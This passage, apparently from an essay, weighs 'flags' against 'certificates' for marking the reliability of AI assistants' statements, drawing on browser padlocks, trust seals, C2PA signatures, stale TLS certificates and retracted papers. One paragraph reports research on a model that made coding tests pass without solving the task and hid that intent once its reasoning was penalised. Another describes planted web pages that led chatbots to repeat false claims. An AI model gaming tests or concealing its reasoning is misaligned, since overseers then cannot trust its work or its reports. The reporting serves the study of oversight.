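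In practice, an attacker's tries are rarely independent. If a checker gives the same verdict however a claim is worded, rewording the claim doesn't give the attacker another chance. But a checker with a blind spot performs worse than the table shows, because an attacker who finds the blind spot can use it every time.

### Limits, fees and penalties

The simplest defence is to make the first verdict on a claim final, which keeps the attacker's chance of getting a certificate at 10%. The checker then has to recognise when a claim is a rewording of an earlier one and when a new account belongs to the same attacker.

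Another defence is to charge for each try. A true statement gets a certificate 47.5% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, so at $1 a try an honest author pays about $2.11 on average for a certificate and an attacker pays $10. The attacker pays 4.75 times as much, which is the ratio of the two pass rates. If a certificate is worth more than 4.75 times as much to the attacker as to the honest author, no fee will keep out the attacker without also driving away the honest author.

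Penalties fall only on people who get caught. If an attacker gains $1,000 from a false certificate and has a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty above $2,000 makes the attempt unprofitable. To impose it, the issuer has to know who applied. A flag scheme has no applicants, so it is harder to find someone to punish for a missing flag.

An attacker may also skip the check and copy the tick. The issuer can prevent this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, as long as the reader's software verifies it.

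### What happened to the padlock

The best-documented case of attackers adapting to a certificate comes from web browsers. For years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any page that used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. The padlock meant that outsiders could not read or alter the traffic between the user and the site, but it was not evidence that the site's owner was honest.

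Criminals soon obtained padlocks for their phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Anderson reports in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* that about 5% of phishing sites had one in late 2016 and 49% had one two years later. By early 2021, 83% of phishing sites used HTTPS, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021*.

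These criminals took advantage of what people thought a padlock meant. Their connections were encrypted, so the padlocks were correct, and even a checker with a miss rate of zero would not have stopped them.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. Only 11% thought the padlock indicated a secure connection and nothing more. Most (74%) took it to mean that the website was secure, and 51% that it was safe to enter data there. When they saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop, 74% said they would probably continue with an order if the padlock was present, compared with 50% if it was missing.

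People may be less careful when nobody asks them to judge a site. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) studied a premium certificate for sites whose owners had passed a longer identity check. Chrome showed the owner's legal name beside the address of these sites. For two weeks in January 2019, the researchers hid the name from 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who could see it. Each group had millions of people.

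Thompson and colleagues found that hiding the name made no difference to most of the behaviour they measured, such as submitting forms or downloading files. A criminal who copied a bank's site perfectly but could not get the premium certificate would probably have lost few victims. Users in both groups still saw the ordinary padlock, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to losing the padlock. Still, the result is poor support for relying on people to notice a missing certificate, and the researchers recommend active warnings, such as ones that fill the page.

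### Chrome's switch from certificates to flags

Chrome had already begun to phase out its positive marks. The dates in the table come from VentureBeat's *Chrome will remove secure label on HTTPS sites in September* (2018), Schechter's *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018), HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*, and *HTTPS by default* by Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025).

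| Date | Change in Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" appears on unencrypted pages that collect passwords or card details |
| October 2017 | The flag also appears when users enter other data, and on all unencrypted pages in private browsing |
| July 2018 | The flag appears on all unencrypted pages |
| September 2018 | The word "Secure" disappears from encrypted pages |
| October 2018 | The flag turns red when users enter data |
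| 2023 | A neutral settings icon replaces the padlock |
| October 2026 (as planned in 2025) | Chrome asks permission before first opening an unencrypted public site |

The order of these steps matters. Schechter, a Chrome product manager, explained that unencrypted pages were once too common for Chrome to put a strong red warning on all of them. By the time Chrome flagged every such page, the flag was rare enough to stand out. According to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*, 83 of the top 100 sites then used HTTPS by default, up from 37.

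Chrome could also make this switch because a browser can tell whether each page is encrypted. Coverage is nearly complete and errors are rare, as with Chile's food labels. If a checker covers only half of an assistant's statements, readers can't assume that an unmarked statement is sound.

The flags did not solve phishing either. A phishing site with HTTPS gets no "Not secure" flag, so it looks like any other encrypted site. But Chrome no longer gives it a mark that most people mistake for an endorsement.

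### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

A trust seal does little for a well-known shop but may help a dubious one a lot. If dubious shops apply more often and the check is weak, shops with the seal can be less trustworthy than shops without it. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman found that popular websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without one. Edelman checked more than 500,000 sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically. By those ratings, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

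In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2006) blames adverse selection on the lack of substantial verification, and also points out that a certifier paid only when it approves an applicant has little reason to be strict.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Both sides could be right about what they measured, because a site can follow its privacy policy and still offer harmful downloads. A visitor who took the seal to mean "trustworthy" would still have been misled.

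The ratio that limited the usefulness of fees also determines how much adverse selection would make a certificate misleading. The checker in the worked example passes true statements 4.75 times as often as false ones, so a certificate would be evidence against a statement if each false statement were more than 4.75 times as likely as each true one to reach the checker. A developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing which statements to check instead of waiting for their authors to apply.

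Charging for a certificate does not help if nobody checks the buyer. Twitter's blue tick once meant that the company had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. The company, now called X, sells the tick. The European Commission found that anyone could pay for "verified" status without meaningful verification, and that this deceived users (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

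*European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the fine came on 5 December 2025, almost two years after the Commission opened its case. The fine also covered X's advertising records and its failure to give researchers access to public data, so the tick accounts for only part of the €120 million. The case still shows that a regulator can punish an empty certificate, which is easier to identify than a missing warning.

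### Signed photographs

A certificate can be forged even if it has a digital signature. C2PA, an industry standard, lets a camera attach a signed record of a picture's origin, known as a *content credential*. Attackers could forge a signed reliability mark in much the same way as this provenance label.

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Users then got the camera to sign images it had not captured, including an AI-generated one. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, suspended the service and later announced that it would revoke all the credentials it had issued, according to the notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

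The suspension did not stop the forgeries because it only kept new users from installing credentials, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Cameras that already had credentials could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Online validation tools also still accepted pictures from cameras whose credentials Nikon had revoked, although C2PA's software kit contains code to check for revocation.

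Signatures are especially hard to protect in a camera, because the attacker can own the camera. An AI developer can sign certificates on its own servers, but a serious flaw there would still cast doubt on every certificate it had issued, just as honest photographers lost their credentials because of Nikon's flaw. By contrast, a flaw that lets falsehoods go unflagged does not make the existing flags less accurate.

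### Pages written for chatbots to cite

Attackers can also plant false evidence instead of attacking the checker itself. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted a made-up article to a personal website, ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating its claims. A program that compared their answers with the cited page would have found them fully supported.

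Estimates of how often this works vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found such claims in only 5% of answers and links to Pravda sites in 8%. They argue that chatbots mostly cite the network when better sources don't cover the subject. If so, an attack works best on obscure questions that few reliable pages cover.

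An attacker can defeat both schemes by planting a page that supports a false claim, which can remove an "unsupported" flag as easily as it can secure a "supported by source" certificate. The attacker's chance of success no longer depends on the miss rate, because the checker has correctly found a page that supports the claim. The best defence is probably to accept only sources that outsiders cannot write, such as official drug leaflets. This reduces coverage, which is why the program in the ibuprofen example could not judge the sentence about paracetamol.

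Certificates have one advantage here because they can name the source. A reader who sees "Supported by a personal website" has a reason to hesitate, while a missing flag doesn't show where the claim came from. Google may be making sources less visible. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews*, reports an apparent desktop test that removes the card of source links beside the summary.

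### Why providers drop their own flags

Providers have reasons to weaken a scheme too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the phrase "I'm not sure" helped people reject wrong medical answers, but it also made them less willing to use the system. A company that competes for users may therefore decide not to use the most helpful flag.

Medical disclaimers have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

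| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. Answers to questions about drug safety and interactions, like the one about ibuprofen, included disclaimers least often, at 2.5% across all years. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in only 0.3% of these answers.

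The results for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included disclaimers in 26–69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, so a simple average of the four would be about 10% rather than 1.05%. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* also conflicts with the trend. It found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma's team found them in at most 11.7% of the same model's answers about mammograms. The wording of the question probably makes a large difference.

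Advice to see a doctor has persisted much better than admissions of incompetence. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 227 questions from real patients. 97% of the answers recommended seeing a medical professional, and more urgent cases drew more urgent advice.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest audit, found the same split in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. 85% of the answers recommended a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified. 21 of the models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%.

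Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across model generations, and Anthropic's models hardly ever included the disclaimer in any version tested. But some other developers' models included it less often in newer versions. When a patient asked the question, the rate dropped from 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 51% for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

Models also gave fewer warnings to people who sounded like experts. When the same case came from a clinician, 66% of answers recommended a professional, compared with 95% when it came from a patient or relative. This is sensible if the user is a clinician, but a model can infer that only from the user's writing style.

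None of this proves that companies removed disclaimers to please users. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. They found that models that read medical images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought disclaimers were less necessary for those models. Losing the disclaimers may also matter little, because a sentence such as "I am not a doctor" does not identify which part of an answer is doubtful.

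A provider can also keep a flag but make it hard to see. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a February 2026 Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, found that Google's health disclaimer appeared only after users clicked "Show more". Even then it came at the end, in smaller, lighter type. Google replied that the summaries themselves often recommend medical attention when appropriate.

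Under certificates, a provider is tempted to issue too many marks, which an auditor can catch more easily than missing flags. Suppose the provider in the worked example secretly stops checking. Under flags, it can claim that warnings are missing because the assistant has improved. An auditor who examines 200 unmarked statements would expect about 20 errors instead of the usual 13, a difference that could be chance. If the provider instead certifies statements without checking them, the auditor would expect 20 errors among 200 certified statements instead of about five, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

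### Training that discourages doubt

Models may learn to withhold flags even if nobody wants them to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Developers who select models for high scores on these tests will therefore favour models that guess confidently.

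Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so it does better to say "I don't know". A model that is more than 75% sure gains points on average by answering. This change would help only if the tests that developers compete on adopted it.

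Penalties for bad behaviour can also suppress admissions of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that cheated on coding tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its written reasoning often revealed the plan. When the researchers penalised reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. They therefore advise developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

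### Whether outside checkers avoid the problem

One reply is that a separate checker should assess the model's answers. The checker is not rewarded for hiding the model's doubts, and it can flag confident errors that the model itself would never flag. But this works only if the checker can see the relevant evidence and the model does not learn to pass its checks without answering correctly.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise several files, and it cannot open one of them but does not say so. The summary may look complete, so a checker needs the log of the model's actions to detect the omission. Certificates make it easier to enforce checking the log, because a developer can refuse to certify a summary unless the log shows that the model opened every file. A model that conceals that it could not open a file then gets no certificate, whereas under flags its summary could go unflagged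 and be mistaken for a complete one.

The other difficulty arises when a developer uses the checker to improve the answers. Suppose the checker examines 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and certifies 875 in the first round, 20 of them wrongly. The assistant then rewrites every rejected statement until it passes, and each round of rewriting corrects half of the remaining errors in the rejected statements. All 1,000 statements eventually receive certificates, about 33 of them wrongly. The rewriting removes about 67 of the 100 errors, but the share of certificates that are false rises from 2.3% to 3.3%. If the rewrites changed only the wording, all 100 false statements would eventually pass.

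A model trained to satisfy the checker may learn to be accurate, or it may learn which errors the checker misses. Developers can reduce the risk of the latter by training with one checker and issuing certificates with another that has different weaknesses. They can also have people examine a random sample of certified statements and keep the results out of training.

Machine-checked proofs hold up best against repeated attempts, because a sound kernel rejects every invalid proof, however many the model submits, as long as the model cannot change the statement it has to prove. With any weaker check, a developer who allows unlimited retries gives its own assistant the same advantage as the attacker with the herbal capsule, because the assistant can keep trying until a wrong answer passes.

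## What happens to flags and certificates when the facts change

A statement can also become false without anyone attacking it. Suppose an assistant correctly gives the maximum daily dose of a drug, and a year later the manufacturer lowers that dose. Under a flagging system, the old figure stays unmarked until somebody notices the change and flags it. If the figure was certified instead, it keeps its tick until the certificate expires, and a certificate with no end date can leave the tick on the wrong dose indefinitely. *Revocation*, the withdrawal of a certificate before its stated end, can remove the tick sooner, but it also depends on somebody noticing the change.

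Flags can also become outdated. If a trial confirms the hypothesis about gut bacteria, a "speculative" flag will keep readers doubtful until someone removes it. If researchers confirmed 5% of such hypotheses a year and nobody reviewed the flags, more than a fifth of the flags would be outdated after five years.

### How many marks are out of date at any time

Suppose true statements go out of date at random at a rate r a year, so that the chance of a statement still being true t years after a check is e^(−rt). The checker re-examines each certified statement every T years, corrects it if necessary and issues a new certificate. The certificates in force at any moment then have ages spread evenly between 0 and T. Averaging over those ages gives:

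Stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The formula follows from *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, in which Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how often a search engine must revisit web pages to keep its copies current. They crawled about 720,000 pages a day for four months in 1999 and found that changes to the pages fitted the random pattern well. Statements by AI assistants may fit it less well, since one new leaflet can make many statements false on the same day.

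If 10% of statements go out of date each year (r = 0.1), the formula gives these results:

| Certificate lifetime | Stale share | Checks a year for 10,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 21.3% | 2,000 |
| 1 year | 4.8% | 10,000 |
| 90 days | 1.2% | 40,600 |
| 47 days | 0.6% | 77,700 |

Replacing one-year certificates with 90-day ones leaves about 360 fewer stale certificates in every 10,000 but requires four times as much checking. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, only 81% of the statements that stay true would pass four checks in a row.

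Under flags, the stale share depends on how long people take to notice a change. A statement is true for an average of 1/r years, then wrong and unflagged for an average of D years. If someone then corrects it and the cycle repeats, the stale share of unflagged statements is rD / (1 + rD), or roughly rD when delays are short. A six-month delay gives 4.8%, the same as one-year certificates, because a statement that goes out of date during a one-year certificate waits about six months on average for the next check. Flags therefore leave a smaller stale share if people notice changes in less than about half a certificate's lifetime.

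The difference is much larger if checking stops altogether. When a developer closes its checking team, all the one-year certificates lapse within a year. The unflagged statements still look sound, though after five years 39% of those that were true will have become false.

### Web certificates

The certificate behind a browser's padlock links a website's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority verifies the link and signs the certificate. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, treat the certificate as a stored result of that check, which goes stale when the facts behind it change. For example, someone who sells a domain may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner's site.

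The certificate authority can revoke a stale certificate, but many browsers would not detect the revocation. Ma and colleagues report that Chrome and Edge did not check whether ordinary sites' certificates had been revoked, because of concerns about speed and privacy. Firefox and Safari could check, but they generally accepted the certificate if they got no response, so an attacker who could intercept the connection could also block the check and get a revoked certificate accepted.

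Expiry works better because the browser needs only the date on the certificate. Ma and colleagues simulated cutting the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 90 and found that this would reduce the total time certificates spend stale by about 75%. The formula above predicts 77%.

Certificate authorities and browser makers have since agreed to shorten certificate lifetimes further. Their joint standards body, the CA/Browser Forum, passed *Ballot SC081v3* in April 2025, with 25 certificate authorities in favour, five abstaining and none against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. Under the schedule in DigiCert's *TLS/SSL certificate validity*, the maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. According to the ballot, a certificate records the facts at one point in time, and revocation is unreliable because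 several parties have to act before it protects anyone.

The ballot will also cut how long a certificate authority can reuse a check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Without the shorter limit, an authority could keep issuing new 47-day certificates based on a check from the previous year. An AI developer that renewed its ticks automatically, without looking at the sources again, would make the same mistake.

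A warning can achieve little when the fix depends on people responding to it. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks*, matched private keys that had leaked online with the certificates that used them. Anyone with such a key might be able to impersonate the site. According to daily.dev's *2,622 valid certificates exposed*, a summary of the research, the keys matched about 140,000 certificates, of which 2,622 were still valid in September 2025. Most of the rest had probably expired. The researchers sent 4,300 emails to 600 organisations, and only 9% replied. Contacting the certificate authorities directly worked much better, and by January 2026 only 84 of the certificates were still valid.

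### The FDA's "healthy" claim

An expiry date on a certificate doesn't help if the check itself is out of date. FDA's *Food Labeling* (2024), which redefined "healthy" on American food packets, describes how the agency's 1994 criteria certified the wrong foods. Those criteria limited fat, cholesterol and sodium and required a minimum amount of at least one beneficial nutrient, such as iron or fibre, but they did not limit added sugars. Salmon was too fatty to qualify, while some highly sweetened cereals could be called healthy and would have kept passing however often they were retested.

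The FDA says that a food without the "healthy" claim is not necessarily unhealthy. But for three decades salmon could not carry the claim while some sugary cereals could, so a missing certificate could also mislead shoppers.

The new rule requires a minimum amount of food from a recommended group, such as whole grains or fruit, and limits added sugars, saturated fat and sodium. In a handout, the FDA compares a cereal with 12 grams of sugars, which the old criteria allowed, to one with 2.5 grams of added sugars, which is within the new limit of 5 grams for such a cereal. The FDA also lists fortified white bread and highly sweetened yogurt as examples of products that no longer meet the criteria.

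These products can still carry the claim for now. Manufacturers have been able to use the new criteria since 28 April 2025, but those relying on the old ones have until 25 February 2028 to comply. That deadline still stood on 1 December, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *FDA’s updated healthy claim gives food brands a reason to review packaging*. For nearly three years, then, two cereals on the same shelf can both be labeled "healthy" under different criteria, and shoppers can't tell from the word alone which criteria each one met.

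Part of the basis for the new criteria has already changed. The rule's food groups come from the federal Dietary Guidelines for 2020–2025, and plain dairy products qualify automatically only if they are low-fat or fat-free. Gibson Dunn's *HHS and USDA Publish Updated Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2026) explains that the government replaced those guidelines in January with ones that favour full-fat dairy, but that the replacement did not amend the rule. Food Processing's *FDA Reveals its 2026 Food Safety To-Do List* reports that the FDA plans to work on aligning the claim with the new advice, and in June the FDA (2026) listed a question-and-answer guide to the claim among its planned publications.

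The new guidelines also depart from the report of the government's own scientific advisory committee, so the official standard can change even when the evidence has not. The label "Meets the FDA's 2024 criteria" would still be accurate after such a change, but "healthy" on its own might not be.

### Retracted papers

Scientific publishing relies on revocation alone. Many readers treat publication in a peer-reviewed journal as a certificate, and it has no expiry date. If serious errors or misconduct come to light, the journal can retract the paper, but people may go on citing it.

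In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without warning readers. These problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a visible warning, compared with the 18-hour wait for a typical health note on X. If the dose statements in the earlier calculation took an average of 3.68 years to correct, about 27% of them would be wrong at any given time.

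Wikipedia citations of retracted papers tended to take longer to fix when other researchers had cited the paper often, perhaps because editors hesitated to challenge a source that seemed authoritative. Citations flagged by RetractionBot, a program that marks retracted papers in Wikipedia's reference lists, tended to get fixed sooner. The bot alerts editors, but a person usually still has to correct the text.

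AI models often miss retractions, even those announced well before their training data ended. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training cut-offs. Without web access, GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B recognised 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 12%. The models often gave wrong reasons for the retractions they did recognise. A recent training cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a model will take account of everything published before that date.

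Web access doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for two overviews of the topic and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. The three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in its overviews for eight of the 15 topics, compared with two for Microsoft Copilot. Newer or paid versions may do better, but a tool designed for research won't necessarily check for retractions.

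In an earlier test described in the AI Incident Database, GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It cited retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in only three.

Models also sometimes say that valid papers have been retracted. Thelwall's models rarely did so, making 55 false claims of retraction in about 49,000 usable answers. But Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots wrongly said that almost 18% of the unretracted papers by one author, Boldt, had been retracted, compared with about 4.5% of valid papers by others. Journals have retracted many of Boldt's other papers, so the chatbots may have based their answers on the author. A developer who used a model's memory to flag retracted work would therefore miss many retractions and wrongly flag some valid papers. Looking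 up each paper in a current database of retractions would be safer.

### Answers that people save or copy

An assistant that reads the current drug leaflet before answering can give the new dose on the day the manufacturer publishes it. If it reads a Wikipedia page instead, it may repeat a finding that a journal retracted three years ago. An answer based on live retrieval is only as current as its source, and retrieval does not correct answers the assistant gave last year.

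Suppose the woman with the sore knee emails the AI's answer to her brother. If the developer later flags one of its sentences, the flag might appear in her chat history, but it won't reach the email. Similarly, Nordqvist points out that a "healthy" claim can stay in circulation after the manufacturer removes it from the packet, because shops' online catalogues may still show old pictures.

A copied certificate can't be withdrawn from the email either, but it can include its scope, the evidence used, the date of the check and an expiry date. It might read: "Maximum dose checked on 5 December 2026 against the manufacturer's leaflet of March 2026. Valid until 5 March 2027." In April the brother would know that the certificate had expired, even without access to the assistant. These details have to be part of the text, because a coloured tick may disappear when someone copies the answer.

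Recording the evidence also makes revocation faster. When the manufacturer revises the leaflet, the developer can find every certificate that relied on the old version and withdraw them all that day, without waiting for users to report errors. To reach people who have saved answers, the developer could add a link to a page showing whether the certificate is still valid. But the brother would have to follow the link, and the developer would then learn that someone was still reading the answer. Browser makers dropped similar checks partly because of privacy.

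### Settled facts, breaking news and disputed science

Different kinds of statements need different lifetimes. The next table uses the formula and illustrative rates of change to find the longest lifetime that keeps the stale share at or below 1%.

| Statement | Average time until it changes | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The date of a well-documented battle | 1,000 years | 20 years |
| A drug's maximum dose | 10 years | 73 days |
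| The death toll in a current disaster | 1 day | 29 minutes |

When certificates for settled facts expire often, rechecking those facts mostly wastes effort that could go to other statements. A certificate for a machine-checked proof needs no expiry date, but its issuer should be able to revoke it if someone finds a bug in the proof checker.

Fast news has the opposite problem, because hardly any checker can keep up with it. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out the best schedule for five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, when the checker can make only five checks a day in total. To keep as many items as possible up to date, it should check each of the first four between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and ignore the fastest one, because any check on that item would soon be out of date. Their calculation treats all items as equally important, but during a flood the death toll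 or an evacuation order may matter more than many stable facts.

As with forecasts, a developer can often certify that a source made a claim, rather than certify the claim itself. "The fire service reported 12 deaths at 2 p.m. on 5 December" stays true even if the toll later rises.

Disputed science changes less predictably. A question may stay open for ten years and then be settled by one large trial, so a fixed expiry date will usually come too early or too late. It makes more sense to recheck a statement whenever a relevant study is published or retracted, with a distant expiry date in case the checker misses the news. The certificate should cover the state of the evidence, for instance "Two small trials support this and one does not, as of December 2026".

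Flags on disputed claims also need review dates, but letting them expire automatically is risky because, in a scheme that has only flags, readers may take a flag's disappearance to mean that someone has resolved the doubt. An overdue "speculative" flag should therefore stay with its date showing, or change to "not checked since 2026", until someone rechecks the evidence.

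## Choosing between flags, certificates and both

Someone who trusts every unflagged statement will accept more falsehoods than someone who trusts only certified ones, but will have less to recheck. Which habit is better depends on how much harm a false statement does and how much work rechecking takes.

### What each scheme costs a reader

On average, out of 1,000 statements, the checker in the worked example judges 62.5 unsound, of which 40 are false. It passes 437.5, of which 10 are false, and leaves 500 unexamined, of which 50 are false. Let L be the loss from acting on a falsehood and k the loss from rechecking a statement, and assume that rechecks are always correct.

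- A reader who trusts unflagged statements and rechecks the flagged ones pays 60L + 62.5k.
- A reader who trusts certified statements and rechecks everything else pays 10L + 562.5k.

Certificates spare the reader 50 falsehoods but require 500 extra rechecks, so they are the better choice when L is more than ten times k. If the woman with the sore knee takes two minutes to look something up in a drug leaflet, certificates suit her better when acting on a falsehood would be worse for her than losing 20 minutes.

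The two readers differ only in what they do with the 500 unexamined statements, so the break-even point depends on the share of those statements that are false and not on the checker's accuracy. If 10% are false, the readers break even when L is ten times k. If 1% are false, they break even when L is 100 times k. As assistants improve, trusting unexamined statements therefore becomes the better choice for more readers.

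Readers can also recheck every answer or none. The next table gives the lowest loss a reader can achieve under each scheme, in multiples of k.

| Loss from a falsehood (L) | Flags | Certificates | Three-state scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5k | 362.5 | 500 | 362.5 |
| 20k | 1,000 | 762.5 | 762.5 |
| 100k | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the top row it is best to trust everything, and in the bottom row to recheck everything, so the marks don't help in either. In the rows between, the three-state scheme matches whichever of the others is better, because each reader can decide what to do about "not checked". A student settling a bet and a nurse preparing a dose could therefore use the same page. This assumes that both understand the marks and that the extra marks don't distract them.

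### The argument for flags

1. Most of a good assistant's statements are true, so only a few are doubtful.
2. A rare mark draws attention, so readers check where errors are most likely.
3. A flagged statement stays on the page with the reason for doubt beside it, so readers can still use a promising speculation.
4. Flags therefore prevent much of the harm for little effort, and lose little that is useful.

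Some evidence suggests that marks direct attention. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 26 creative professionals an assistant that quoted from research documents about climate storytelling. It underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source. Of 1,340 quotes, 84 were yellow or red, and 79 of those were wrong. People who hovered over both kinds of underline averaged 3.2 hovers per low-confidence underline and 0.9 per high-confidence one. The researchers did not review the green quotes, so the miss rate is unknown.

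One objection to flags is that most become false alarms as assistants improve. In the worked example, 86% of the improved assistant's flags are false alarms. Rechecking its flagged statements is still worthwhile if L is more than about seven times k, but readers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking.

A harder objection to answer is that flags draw attention away from errors the checker never reached. Those errors account for 50 of the 60 falsehoods that a reader of flags accepts. A developer could address this by checking nearly every statement, as Chrome could check nearly every page when it switched from marking encrypted pages to marking unencrypted ones. Where that is impossible, the remedy is to adopt a three-state scheme that shows which statements are unchecked.

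### The argument for certificates

1. An assistant can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so good prose is no evidence of truth.
2. The developer can usually check a statement more cheaply than the reader can, so the burden should fall on the developer, whose product makes the claim.
3. If the checker breaks down or runs out of time, the statement goes without a certificate and nobody receives a false assurance.
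4. Readers should therefore rely on a statement only once it has passed a check.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that fluent writing misleads readers. In the study, 81 people rated short academic texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were fabricated, such as a history of silk under a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Without any mark, the fabricated texts averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. With a sidebar showing how many claims had been verified, the fabricated texts averaged 3.93 and the true ones 8.08.

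The researchers made sure the sidebar was always right, so the result is a best case. The sidebar also appeared beside both true and false texts, so the experiment does not show how people treat a text with no mark.

Leaving an answer uncertified is safe only if readers notice that the certificate is missing. In Chrome, removing the premium certificate barely changed what users did. A visible "not checked" label would help, but the scheme would then have three states again.

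Critics can also say that certificates don't really put the burden of checking on the developer. In the comparison of checking effort, the reader who relies on certificates does nine times as many rechecks as the one who relies on flags. Defenders can reply that nobody needs to recheck a sentence they won't act on, and that a developer who wants users to rely on more of an answer has a reason to check more of it. That reason is stronger if users would leave for an assistant with more certificates.

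### What certificates leave out

Many readers will ignore uncertified statements instead of rechecking them. In the worked example, for every 1,000 statements, they would avoid 90 falsehoods but lose 472.5 true statements, more than half of the true ones.

Those losses would not fall evenly. The automatic score that Zhang and colleagues designed searches the web for each claim and gives each source a weight:

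weight = reputation × (share of the claim's key terms found)³

The reputation value is 1 for government sites, universities, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for Reddit and Medium, and 0.5 for most other sites. A government page containing all the key terms therefore counts 16 times as much as an ordinary site containing half of them. In a test on 200 AI answers, the score averaged 0.79 for answers about established knowledge and 0.64 for answers about recent events.

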